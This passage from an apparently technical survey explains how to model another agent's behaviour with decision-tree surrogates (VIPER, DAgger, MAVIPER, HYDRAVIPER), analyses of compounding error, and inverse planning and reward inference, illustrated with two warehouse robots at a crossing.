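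The remedy is minimal cost-complexity pruning, which is also part of CART. It charges a price $\alpha$ for each leaf and looks for the subtree with the lowest total cost

$$C_\alpha(T) = E(T) + \alpha\, L(T)$$

where $E(T)$ is the number of errors on the training examples and $L(T)$ is the number of leaves. Raising the price from zero gives a sequence of ever smaller trees. At the crossing, the full tree has four leaves and no errors. Once a leaf costs more than 3 errors, it's cheaper to drop the battery split, and once it costs more than 12, it's cheaper to drop everything and always predict "go". The two-leaf tree, "yield if A is near", never appears. It has 23 errors, so it beats the three-leaf tree only if a leaf costs more than 20 errors, and by then the single leaf is cheaper still.

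The modeller then picks a tree from the sequence, ideally by its accuracy on examples not used to grow it. Choosing the three-leaf tree brings back the three wrong predictions and removes battery from the list of features.

The loss is larger when some mistakes are worse than others. If a collision is as bad as 100 needless stops, the leaf for near and unloaded encounters should predict "go", since three collisions outweigh 27 needless stops. Every leaf of the three-leaf tree then predicts "go", so the splits on distance and load no longer affect the prediction. The battery split, which pruning removes first, would let A drive on in 27 encounters with no collisions in the log.

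### The traffic experiment

Bewley and colleagues tested this method in a simulator with 11 vehicles on five tracks. All the vehicles followed the same policy, so each supplied examples. One of the two hand-written target policies was a decision tree with 39 leaves and six features. The other kept some of the tree's logic but took account of more vehicles and adjusted its speed by proportional feedback, in which larger errors lead to larger corrections.

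They balanced the 125,000 training examples so that rare actions carried as much weight as common ones. This helps CART learn the rare actions, but the shares in the leaves no longer match how often each action occurs. If we balanced the crossing log this way, the share of dashes among near, unloaded encounters would fall from 10% to about 4%.

The trees matched the targets on unseen states as follows:

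| Tree | Target that is a tree | Target with feedback control |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest tested | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Second smallest | Over 95% | Over 95% |
| Largest | Over 99.9% | At most about 97.5% |

Each leaf of a tree predicts one fixed action, so the tree can only approximate the second target's smooth response with steps. Before pruning, the second target's tree was much larger than the first's.

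The choice of features mattered more than the pruning. When Bewley and colleagues gave CART only the six features that the first target used, instead of all 308 candidates, accuracy improved by less than a quarter of a point for all but the more heavily pruned trees. When they instead gave it only the distance, direction, velocity and heading of nearby vehicles, which someone unfamiliar with the road might think sufficient, the trees were clearly less accurate and drove very badly. These features contain nothing about junctions. Trees fitted only on the largest track did well on the others, unlike those fitted only on the smallest.

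Bewley and colleagues also used the trees to drive for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and counted collisions and traffic jams. Even fairly heavily pruned trees averaged only one or two failures for the first target and three or four for the second. Medium-sized trees did better than the largest ones, possibly because a tree with fewer leaves changes acceleration less often, but with so few failures, the difference may also be due to a couple of crashes.

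A smaller tree may drive more smoothly than a larger one but still be much jerkier than the policy it copies. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree copied a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes, but it switched rapidly between strong pushes in opposite directions, whereas the network made fine adjustments.

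### Targets that nobody wrote by hand

The operations chosen for the traffic experiment could generate all six of the first target's features. When the target is a policy learned by a neural network, there is no guarantee that the chosen operations can generate its features.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026) fitted CART trees to networks that steer five drones around a grid as they look for three targets and send each other messages (*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*). Here too, good features made more difference than anything else. Using only the 14 numbers each drone observes, the trees matched the networks 78.2% of the time. Adding designed features for positions and distances raised this to 89.4%, adding features of the messages raised it to 94.7%, and adding features of the task, such as which targets the drones had already captured,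 raised it to 97.9%.

But those trees have about 1,800 leaves each. Limiting them to 10 levels instead of 15 reduces fidelity to 91.2%, while allowing 20 raises it by only 0.4 points and more than doubles the number of leaves. A tree with 1,800 leaves is too large to hold in mind, and Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes around the decisions that could lead to a collision. The full tree is mainly for a computer to check. So the method works on learned policies, at least in a simple grid world, but the trees may not stay small enough to read.

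Farooq and Iqbal also found that 68% of the disagreements occurred when a drone had at least three neighbours in communication range, and only 7% when another drone was within two cells. The errors therefore seem more likely to concern teamwork than collision avoidance.

### Trees that also model value and change

A tree grown only to predict actions leaves out differences that don't affect the next action. When A is far away, B goes whether its battery is full or nearly empty, so CART doesn't split those encounters by battery level, even though a robot about to run out of power is in a very different situation from one that has just charged.

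Bewley and Lawry (2020), in *TripleTree*, grow trees that group states by three things: the action, the value (the total reward that followed, with later rewards counting for less) and the change in the state by the next step. For each possible split they calculate the reduction $Q$ in each kind of impurity, divide it by the impurity at the root so that the three are comparable, and add them up with weights chosen by the modeller:

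$$Q^* = \theta_A \frac{Q^{A}}{I^{A}_{\text{root}}} + \theta_V \frac{Q^{V}}{I^{V}_{\text{root}}} + \theta_D \frac{Q^{D}}{I^{D}_{\text{root}}}$$

Setting $\theta_V$ and $\theta_D$ to zero gives an ordinary policy tree. The method also records how often the agent moves from one leaf to another, so a modeller can trace likely routes through the tree. The method needs a record of rewards, which an outside observer won't have.

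Bewley and Lawry first tried this on a vehicle driving back and forth along a straight road. With equal weights, a 200-leaf tree predicted actions and changes almost as well as trees grown for those purposes alone, but it was noticeably worse at predicting value. They then applied the method to a neural network that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. The resulting 450-leaf tree is too big to read as a flowchart, so they plotted its leaves as regions of the state space. The plots showed that the network treated the two sides differently, although the task is symmetric. It took wider approaches from the right, and from that side it sometimes missed the landing zone and had to shuffle along the ground. It also tended to overshoot when righting itself from a tilt in one direction. None of this was apparent from the network's high score. A plain policy tree would also have had difficulty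 showing it, because these patterns depend on where the actions lead.

Bewley's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, extends this work to how agents change as they learn. It leaves systems of several interacting agents and thorough tests with users for future work.

### When the tree finds the wrong feature

The main weakness of all these trees is that they can use only the features they are given, and CART picks whichever feature best separates the actions, whether or not the target responds to it. For example, B shows an amber light when its battery is low, so splitting on the light and splitting on the battery both leave an impurity of 0, and the choice between them is arbitrary. If the log wrongly recorded a full battery in one of B's three dashes, the battery split would leave an impurity of 0.019 and CART would choose the light. CART can therefore choose a proxy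 over the real cause just because the proxy was measured more accurately.

A fidelity score measured on the same kind of data cannot reveal this. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove it with a model that has two inputs that are always equal. The model uses one input and the surrogate uses the other, so they agree on every case. They then built a deliberately objectionable model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and fitted readable rules to it that left both out. One set matched the model in 98.2% of cases. Of the law students who saw the model itself, 9.1% said they would trust it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw only these rules, though each group had only about ten people.

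A surrogate can also use a feature that the original model doesn't. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) points out that when criminal history and age are correlated with race, a surrogate that uses race can closely match the predictions of a model that never does. An engineer could then mistake a fair model for a biased one, or the reverse.

If an agent only needs predictions, a stand-in feature is harmless as long as it stays correlated with the feature it replaces. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup is always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which stops working if somebody moves the bowl.

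Features that result from the target's own actions can be especially misleading. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on, and it drives badly. They tested this idea in several games and control tasks by adding the previous action to the inputs. The imitators still had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but they needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never did. In Pong, the imitator with the extra input predicted the demonstrations better but played worse.

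A decision tree can also be accurate without being useful. Suppose A logs B's behaviour at every step, and B changes what it is doing once in 20 steps. The rule "B does what it did last time" is right 95% of the time but wrong at every change, which is when A needs a prediction. If the log includes B's speed after it has started to brake, a tree can identify yielding perfectly, but too late for A to use the prediction. A modeller should leave out any feature that A could not know before B decides.

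That rule doesn't help choose between the battery and the light, since A can know both in advance. For such cases, de Haan and colleagues train policies that rely on different sets of inputs, then query the expert in the states where those policies disagree most. The battery tree and the light tree predict the same action in all 100 encounters in the log. One query about a near, unloaded B with a low battery and a broken bulb would show which tree is wrong.

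## Choosing which states to learn from

A log covers only states that the target reached. This becomes a problem when the surrogate controls the robot. Suppose the three-leaf tree, which ignores the battery, controls robot B. With A near, no load and a low battery, the original B would dash across, but the tree yields. The robot then waits at the crossing while its battery runs down further, and if another robot arrives, it yields again. The original never waited on a low battery, so the log has no example of what it would do next, and the tree is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this buildup of mistakes compounding error.

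Suppose a task gives one unit of reward per step, and a surrogate disagrees with the target in one of every 1,000 states the target visits. If the surrogate loses one unit for each mistake and then recovers, its average loss is 0.1 units over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200. If the first mistake forfeits the reward for that step and all later ones, the average loss is 4.9 units over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss.

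### How fast the loss grows

The earlier bound limits the loss in return over *T* steps to $\varepsilon TR$, where $\varepsilon$ is the disagreement rate in the target's states and *R* is the range of possible returns. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, combine this with a standard statistical result. After *n* recorded episodes, $\varepsilon$ is at most about $C/n$, where *C* is the logarithm of the number of policies in the class $\Pi$, plus an allowance for an unlucky sample. This gives the classical bound for behaviour cloning (the sign $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors):

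$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; RT\,\frac{C}{n}$$

If the agent can earn up to 1 per step, *R* equals *T* and the bound grows with the square of *T*. The bound assumes that $\Pi$ contains the target's own policy. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010, using an example with three states, that the step that converts errors into lost return cannot be tightened in general.

DAgger, a method that also queries the target in the states that the surrogate reaches, has a different bound:

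$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \mu T\,\frac{C}{n}, \qquad \mu = \max_{s,a}\big[Q(s,\pi(s)) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the target's expected return from state *s* if it takes action *a* once and then follows its own policy. So $\mu$ is the largest drop in return that one wrong action can cause if the target takes over afterwards. If a robot can turn round after entering the wrong aisle, $\mu$ is small and the loss grows in proportion to *T*. But $\mu$ may be as large as *T* for a robot that can drive off a loading dock, and the loss then grows quadratically again. The bound also assumes that $\Pi$ contains the target's policy and that this policy is deterministic.

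Foster and colleagues showed that the classical bound is too pessimistic about behaviour cloning. It counts wrong steps and multiplies by the number of steps, whereas they count episodes that contain any disagreement at all. Until the first disagreement, the surrogate and the target pass through the same states, so the share of such episodes is the same whichever of them is driving. A record of whole episodes also rules out bad candidates quickly. A policy that departs from the target in a tenth of episodes has only about a 4% chance of matching 30 recorded ones, however long they are. For a surrogate fitted by log-likelihood, this leads to

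$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; R\,\frac{C}{n}$$

With up to 1 unit of reward per step, the loss now grows in proportion to *T* even without queries, provided that the class contains the target's policy, the target doesn't act at random, and one rule covers all steps of an episode. A separate rule for each step would make *C* grow with *T*. Under these conditions, no method that queries the target does better for every class of policies. If the target acts at random, the number of episodes needed can again grow with the square of *T*, and querying the target doesn't always prevent this.

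Foster and colleagues tested the result on a simulated walking figure and on the Atari game BeamRider. They rescaled rewards so that episodes of different lengths were comparable, and found that the loss did not grow with episode length. However, the imitators were neural networks with the same architecture as the policies they imitated, so they could represent those policies exactly.

A small tree usually can't match the target policy exactly. If even the best policy in the class disagrees with the target in a share $\varepsilon_0$ of its states, the bound for ordinary behaviour cloning becomes $RT(C/n + \varepsilon_0)$, and more data shrinks only the first term. The trees for the feedback-controlled traffic policy reached at most about 97.5% agreement, and at that level the bound rules nothing out after 40 steps. The newer theory therefore gives little assurance about running a small, readable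 surrogate for a long time.

### When the surrogate only predicts

Robot A uses its model of B only to predict what B will do. The real B chooses its own actions, so a wrong prediction at one crossing doesn't put the model in an unfamiliar state at the next. On the states B visits, the error rate stays at $\varepsilon$ however long the shift lasts.

Errors do compound if A plans several moves ahead by running the surrogate in simulation, because each simulated state depends on the previous prediction. Suppose the surrogate is right 97% of the time at each of ten decisions, and its errors are independent. The simulation then has a 26% chance of departing from what B would do. A can limit this by planning again whenever it sees where B actually is, so that errors accumulate only over the length of one plan.

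The surrogate can still face new states because A's own driving changes, but A can check for this by scoring it on recent encounters.

### Asking about the states that the surrogate reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") in 2011. It works as follows:

1. Fit a surrogate to a record of the target's behaviour.
2. Let the surrogate act, and record the states that it reaches.
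3. Ask the target what it would do in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Refit the surrogate to all the data so far, and return to step 2.

The target labels the new states but doesn't have to drive into them. At the crossing, the three-leaf tree would leave the robot waiting on a low battery, and the target would label those states "go". Suppose this adds ten examples with A near, B unloaded and the battery low. The battery split then prevents 13 errors instead of three. Pruning removed that split first with the original log, but with the new examples it keeps the split for as long as it keeps any.

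But the real B avoids these states by dashing across. In this example, the new data happens to improve the predictions for the real B too. In general, though, a tree with few leaves may use some of its leaves for states that only the surrogate reaches. Bewley warns that choosing queries in this way is likely to make the surrogate a less exact replica. He considers this harmless if the aim is to replace the original with a good, readable controller.

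Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which a policy can perform well without predicting all of the target's actions. The target's first action is random and very hard to learn, but any mistake is easy to correct on the second step. DAgger learns only the correction and still performs perfectly, while a method that learns from the log alone needs a great deal of data. However, DAgger's policy would be useless for predicting the target's first action.

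DAgger also can't show how the target would act in states that the surrogate never reaches, such as what B would do if the bulb were broken. Foster and colleagues constructed an example in which one state reveals which policy the target follows, but the target never visits that state. A learner that deliberately goes there identifies the policy after a few episodes. DAgger doesn't seek out that state, so it does no better than learning from the log.

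### Weighting states by what is at stake

DAgger treats every disagreement as equally bad. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) shows how this can go wrong in a corridor with a prize behind a door just before the left-hand end and a slightly smaller prize at the right-hand end. The target starts in the middle, walks left and goes through the door. A policy that always walks left gets nothing, even though it matches the target everywhere except at the door, while one that always walks right disagrees with the target almost everywhere but earns nearly as much as the target.

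Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore gives each state a weight:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

$V(s)$ is the return that the target can expect from *s* if it follows its own policy. The weight is how much expected return the target would lose by taking the worst possible action once. It is large when a pole is about to fall over and near zero when the choice of action hardly matters. The largest weight in any state is $\mu$, so DAgger's bound in effect treats every mistake as if it were as bad as the worst one, while VIPER weights each mistake according to the state where it happens.

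VIPER follows the same loop as DAgger, but before refitting, it draws a new training set from all the data so far, choosing each example with probability proportional to its weight. It then grows a tree on that set with CART. After the last round, it keeps the tree that did best in validation. When a target has no estimate of *Q*, only a probability for each action, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in place of *Q*.

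DAgger's theoretical guarantees do not fully carry over to trees, because its proof requires a convex learning problem (roughly, one with no misleading local optima), and fitting a tree is not convex. VIPER is therefore a heuristic in this respect, and the evidence for it is experimental.

In the main one, the target was a neural network that played Atari Pong perfectly, beating its opponent by 21 points. The trees saw seven numbers extracted from the screen, such as the position and speed of the ball. Bastani and colleagues looked for the smallest tree that reached a given score:

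| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Both methods query the target in the states that the tree reaches, so this comparison isolates the effect of the weights, which is large. The trees can still be too big to read. The tree for balancing a pole on a cart had only three nodes (one test and two leaves), but the tree for a simulated running cheetah had 9,757 and earned slightly less reward than its network, 4,014 against 4,189. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but still don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the trees perform poorly when no tree approximates the target well.

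Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can check them. For a simplified Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that scored a perfect 250, the same as the network it imitated. A verification program found a flaw that had not appeared in the test games. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it. The network did not have this flaw. They repaired the tree by adding one node at the top, and the program proved that the repaired tree never loses.

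Bewley objects that proofs about the tree may not hold for the network. This seems to miss the aim of this work, which is to use the tree in place of the network. But the flaw in the simplified Pong supports his underlying point. Although both policies had perfect scores, the tree had a flaw that the network didn't, and an engineer who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly blamed the network for it.

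### When several agents get trees

The simplest way to replace both robots' networks with trees is to run VIPER once for each robot while the other keeps its network. But the resulting trees can work badly together, even if each works well with the other robot's network. For example, A's tree can learn to brake when B's battery is low, because B's network then dashes across. If B's tree ignores the battery and yields instead, A still brakes and both robots stand still.

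*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tests this approach, under the name IVIPER, and a joint method, also called MAVIPER. In the joint method, all the trees act together when collecting new states. To weight a state, the algorithm averages over the actions that the agent's teammates might take, instead of assuming they will act as their networks would.

MAVIPER also grows the trees together, one level at a time. Before it splits a node in one agent's tree, it predicts what every agent's finished tree would do in each training example. Because the trees are still incomplete, it makes these predictions with temporary trees fitted to the data at the nodes reached so far. It then discards examples in which more than one agent would act wrongly, on the grounds that one agent's correct action helps little if its teammates fail. It chooses the split using the remaining examples.

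Milani and colleagues compared the methods in three small simulated worlds with episodes of 25 steps. The targets were networks trained with MADDPG, a standard algorithm, and the trees had at most six levels. One baseline was an imitation tree fitted to the networks' records without weighting. The other, fitted Q-iteration, used trees to estimate the value of each action directly.

The clearest difference was in a game where two defenders have to cover two targets while an adversary tries to work out which one is real. With trees of at most four levels, the defenders succeeded this often against the adversary's network:

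| Defenders | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-iteration | 0% |
| Imitation trees | 26% |
| IVIPER | 32% |
| MAVIPER | 76% |
| Original networks | 90% |

The trees show why MAVIPER's defenders did better than IVIPER's. Each MAVIPER defender mostly used features of a different target, while both IVIPER defenders concentrated on the real target, which left the other uncovered and gave the adversary a clue about which was real. Performance fell when Milani and colleagues removed either the new weights or the predictions of teammates' trees.

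Coordination mattered less in other games. In a game where three agents have to spread out over three targets, the methods did about equally well when only one agent used a tree, and MAVIPER did best when all three did. In a pursuit game, two predators using MAVIPER's trees touched network-controlled prey 1.37 times per episode, compared with 0.88 for IVIPER. Predators using the original networks averaged 2.54 touches, so replacing them with MAVIPER's trees lost nearly half of the touches.

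Growing trees jointly is slow. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor, HYDRAVIPER, which coordinates the agents through the training data instead of through joint tree growth. It averages the value estimates of all agents on a team and weights each state by how much the team would lose by taking its worst joint action there. All the agents then learn from the same weighted examples, so the algorithm can fit each tree separately.

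The algorithm saves simulation time in two further ways. It ignores states where the team's actions hardly matter and collects only about enough new episodes to replace them. When choosing among the teams of trees from different rounds, it uses most of its test episodes on the promising ones.

Chen and colleagues used two of the earlier games and added two traffic simulations, with three signal-controlled intersections in Cologne and seven in Ingolstadt. All trees had at most four levels:

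| Task | Networks | Imitation trees | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading out (penalty, lower is better) | 122.7 | 221.2 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 |
| Defending targets (reward, higher is better) | 8.2 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Cologne (queue, lower is better) | 18.9 | 137.7 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| Ingolstadt (queue, lower is better) | 23.0 | 169.4 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 |

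HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER in the two games, did better in traffic, and ran much faster. The running time fell from 5.9 hours to under four minutes for the spreading-out task and from 14.5 hours to 3.1 for Ingolstadt. With a tenth of the simulated episodes, HYDRAVIPER still kept queues about as short as the networks did. The main obstacle to larger teams is that the number of joint actions multiplies with each new member. Dividing the seven Ingolstadt intersections into two groups of neighbours cut the largest set of joint actions from 1,944 to 72 and the running time by 20%. Chen and colleagues knew of no larger coordinated team with readable policies, while other researchers have trained networks for thousands of traffic lights.

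The results for the imitation trees in the traffic simulations come close to demonstrating compounding error. These trees learned from as many episodes as the others, but only from states that the networks reached, and they produced queues over seven times as long as the networks did. However, they also lacked the weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the choice of states.

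### Modelling an outsider

All these methods need query access, which a company has to its own software but robot A doesn't have to a stranger's robot. VIPER and its successors also need the target's value estimates or action probabilities, which a rival has no reason to share. Estimating the probabilities from a log of B's actions is a poor substitute. B never yielded in the 50 encounters where A was far away, so its estimated probability of yielding there is zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which makes the weight infinite even though yielding would delay B only a moment. The weight is only log 0.9 − log 0.1, or about 2.2, when A is near and B is unloaded, where a wrong action could cause a collision.

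Milani and colleagues also had a different aim. They measured how well the trees performed because they intended to deploy them instead of the networks. In Ingolstadt, HYDRAVIPER's trees produced clearly shorter queues than the networks they learned from, which is good for traffic control but makes the trees less faithful models of the networks. Growing the trees jointly doesn't help A either, because B will keep using its own policy whatever tree A fits to it.

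For a single agent with simple behaviour, querying may not help much. In the defence game, the lone adversary succeeded against the network defenders in 46% of episodes with a plain imitation tree, 43% with IVIPER's tree and 40% with MAVIPER's. With its own network, it succeeded in 62%.

VIPER's weighting carries over if A bases the weights on its own losses. VIPER weights each state by what B would lose through a wrong action, whereas A needs to weight it by what A would lose through a wrong prediction. For example, A loses nothing if B wrongly waits on a low battery, though B may end up stranded, but the two collide if A wrongly expects B to wait. A can estimate its losses without knowing anything about B's values, then use them as weights to resample the log before growing the tree.

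A can also collect new data while using its current model, as DAgger does. A drives by the model's predictions, records what B does in the resulting encounters, adds them to the log and refits the model. B's action in each state serves as its label, so A doesn't need to ask for one. If A seeks out 30 more encounters in which B is near and unloaded, and B's battery is low as often as before, A should see about three more dashes, which would double the evidence for the battery split.

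A wrong guess is harmless in a simulator, but here each of those dashes is a near miss or a collision unless A approaches slowly enough to stop. A also sees B's actions only in states that occur, so some gaps will remain unless A probes for them. If B is learning from the same encounters, the older lines of the log describe a policy B no longer follows, so A should not keep all its data the way DAgger does.

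## Models built on goals, beliefs and concepts

A decision tree maps features of the state directly to an action. Another kind of readable model consists of a few inferred quantities, such as B's goals and beliefs, from which the modeller computes B's actions.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

Inverse planning infers goals and beliefs from actions by assuming that the agent plans roughly rationally. In the version that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, set out, the modeller first works out how an agent with goal *g* would act. Let $Q_g(s,a)$ be the return that such an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and plans well afterwards. Then

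$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a')\big)}$$

An action is more likely the more it is worth to an agent with that goal. The number $\beta$ is the agent's consistency. At zero the agent acts at random, and at very high values it always takes the best action. The modeller then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the recorded actions:

$$P(g \mid s_{1:T}, a_{1:T}) \;\propto\; P(g)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

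$P(g)$ is the probability of the goal before the modeller has seen any actions. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), which uses the method to design animations with recognisable goals, starts with all goals equally likely. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) makes a goal less likely the more steps it takes to reach, so an object 10 steps away starts out four times as likely as one 40 steps away.

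At the crossing, suppose B either cares only about deliveries or also cares about reaching its charger. When A is near, B is unloaded and the battery is low, going is worth 2 units more than yielding if B cares about the charger, and 2 units less if it doesn't. With $\beta = 1$, B goes 88% of the time if it cares about the charger and 12% of the time if it doesn't. If both possibilities start out equally likely and predict the same actions in all other encounters, seeing B go once in this situation raises the probability that it cares about the charger to 88%, and seeing it go three times raises it to 99.8%. With $\beta = 0.1$, seeing it go three times raises the probability only to 65%, because a robot that erratic might go even if it didn't care about the charger.

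To predict the next action, the modeller averages over the goals that are still plausible:

$$P(a' \mid s', \text{record}) = \sum_g P(a' \mid s', g)\, P(g \mid \text{record})$$

Baker and colleagues used this framework to model how people interpret behaviour. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went round a wall rather than through a gap in it, participants thought it less likely to be heading for the goal just behind the wall. Inverse planning gives the same result, because going through the gap would have been a shorter route to that goal. The version that best matched the ratings let the goal change partway. This is evidence about how people judge agents, and those judgements may be wrong.

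### Planners and creatures of habit

Inverse planning can make predictions for new places because the map and the goal enter the calculation separately. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used it to predict what an agent would do when the constraints on it changed. Suppose the warehouse installs a second charger on B's side of the crossing, so that crossing no longer gets B to a charger sooner. If yielding is then worth 2 units more than going, the model predicts that B will go only 12% of the time, even though no encounters have been recorded in the new layout.

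That prediction is right only if B plans. If B learned by trial and error to go when its battery is low, and now repeats what worked, it will keep dashing past the new charger. A tree fitted to the old log would then predict B's behavior correctly, while the goal model would not.

*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes the difference between planning and habit in animals. In one study, rats learned to press a lever for food, which the experimenter then paired with illness. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but rats with extensive training continued. An animal that plans can work out that the lever now leads to something bad, whereas a habit changes only after the animal has experienced the action's new consequences.

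Gershman and colleagues also tested whether people allow for habits when predicting what others will do. They showed 264 adults a map on which someone took the same route home either two or eight times, then opened a shortcut. Of those who had seen the route twice, 94% predicted that the person would take the shortcut, as did 86% of those who had seen it eight times. In an earlier study of virtual mazes, most people overlooked half of the shortcuts after nine repetitions. So people overestimate how much others plan, which may also make them too ready to believe a model that explains behaviour by goals.

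This matters for AI agents because many of them are closer to habit than to planning. A neural network that is trained by trial and error and then has its weights fixed maps each state directly to an action. It may still respond sensibly to a new layout if it was trained on many layouts, but good behaviour in one warehouse is no evidence that it will do so in another.

### Mistakes and false beliefs

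An agent can also plan badly, but the standard formula for $P(a \mid s,g)$ treats every departure from the best action as noise at the moment of choice. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2021) distinguishes between pursuing the wrong goal by mistake, stopping planning too early, and slipping when carrying out a good plan. It hypothesizes that the formula explains the first two errors poorly because it assumes that the agent has worked out the value of every state in advance.

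Suppose B heads for the charger, enters a blocked aisle and backs out. Under a model that assumes near-optimal routes, this would be evidence that B didn't want the charger. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models an agent that plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. This method inferred goals from failed and back-tracking attempts more accurately than earlier methods that used the standard formula.

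A false belief can also look like a goal. Perhaps a low battery weakens B's distance sensor, so that B dashes because it believes A is far away. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers goals and beliefs together. Slightly simplified, for an observer who sees the true states, the formula is

$$P(g, b_{1:T} \mid s_{1:T}, a_{1:T}) \;\propto\; P(g)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(b_t \mid s_t)\, P(a_t \mid b_t, g)$$

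where $b_t$ is what the agent believes at step *t*. The action now depends on the agent's belief about the state and not on the state itself.

The charger explanation and the sensor explanation fit the 100 encounters equally well. They give different predictions for the new layout, because a robot that can't see A will dash no matter where its charger is. They also imply different repairs, a charger for one and a sensor for the other.

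Allowing for more explanations makes the calculation slower. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) notes that the computation needed for exact inference grows in proportion to the number of candidate goals, because the modeller has to simulate a plan for each. To keep the list short, its method proposes goals based on recent observations. In a game where an agent spells words with lettered blocks, an "i" placed on an "n" suggests "pink". However, the method may never propose the true goal, and Bayes' rule can only divide the probability among the goals on the list.

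### Different rewards, same behaviour

A modeller without a list of goals can try to infer the target's reward function directly, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. This problem has no unique answer because different reward functions can fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

The formula for $P(a \mid s,g)$ depends on $\beta$ and *Q* only through their product. Doubling every *Q* value and halving $\beta$, which sets how consistently B chooses, therefore leaves B's behaviour unchanged, and no amount of data can distinguish the two cases. The modeller can infer how much B values its charger relative to its deliveries, but not how much it values either in absolute terms.

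Ng, Harada and Russell described another family of equivalent rewards in 1999. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any number attached to each state, and let $\gamma$ be the factor by which the agent discounts rewards one step later. The modeller can replace the reward *R* with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing which policies are best. For example, suppose that every trip ends at the dock and that $\gamma = 1$. Give B a point for each metre it moves towards the dock and take one away for each metre it moves back. However B drives, these points add up to its starting distance from the dock, so they can't affect its choice of route. Someone who read the new reward might conclude that B enjoys approaching the dock, when B may only want to be there.

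Those two changes don't harm prediction, because the policies stay the same in any layout, but other ambiguities do. Senadeera, George and colleagues (2024) point out in *EMOTE* that an agent that moves from one place to another may be attracted to its destination or repelled by its starting point. If B leaves the loading bay for the charger, both explanations fit. They lead to different predictions once somebody removes the charger, because a robot that avoids the loading bay will still leave.

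### Teammates who also model each other

An agent's goals may also concern other agents. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to infer whether one agent is trying to help or hinder another. At the crossing, B may yield because it values A's progress, or because it expects A not to brake. To infer B's goal, the modeller needs to know what B expects of A.

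Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) use a two-phase method in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*. They begin with a list of reward profiles that a teammate might have, such as "cares only about the task" or "acts at random". After each recorded action, they update the probabilities of these profiles by Bayes' rule. The updated probabilities represent what each agent could have concluded about its partner by that point.

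Then they infer a reward for each agent separately. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the agent searches a new room, and that the agent follows a course of action $\zeta$ with probability

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) \propto \exp\big(\theta \cdot \phi(\zeta)\big)$$

where $\phi(\zeta)$ counts how often each feature occurs and $\theta$ holds the weights. The algorithm simulates the agent with its current weights, while the partner acts according to the probabilities from the first phase. If a feature occurs more often in the record than in the simulation, the algorithm raises its weight, and if it occurs less often, it lowers it.

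Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents whose true weights they knew, a medic and an explorer who search a building and evacuate victims together. They recorded 16 runs of 25 steps. These are the explorer's weights:

| Feature | True weight | Learned with the medic's true rewards | Learned with a list that includes them | Learned with a list that omits them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
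| Answering the medic's calls | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Searching | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Evacuating victims | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

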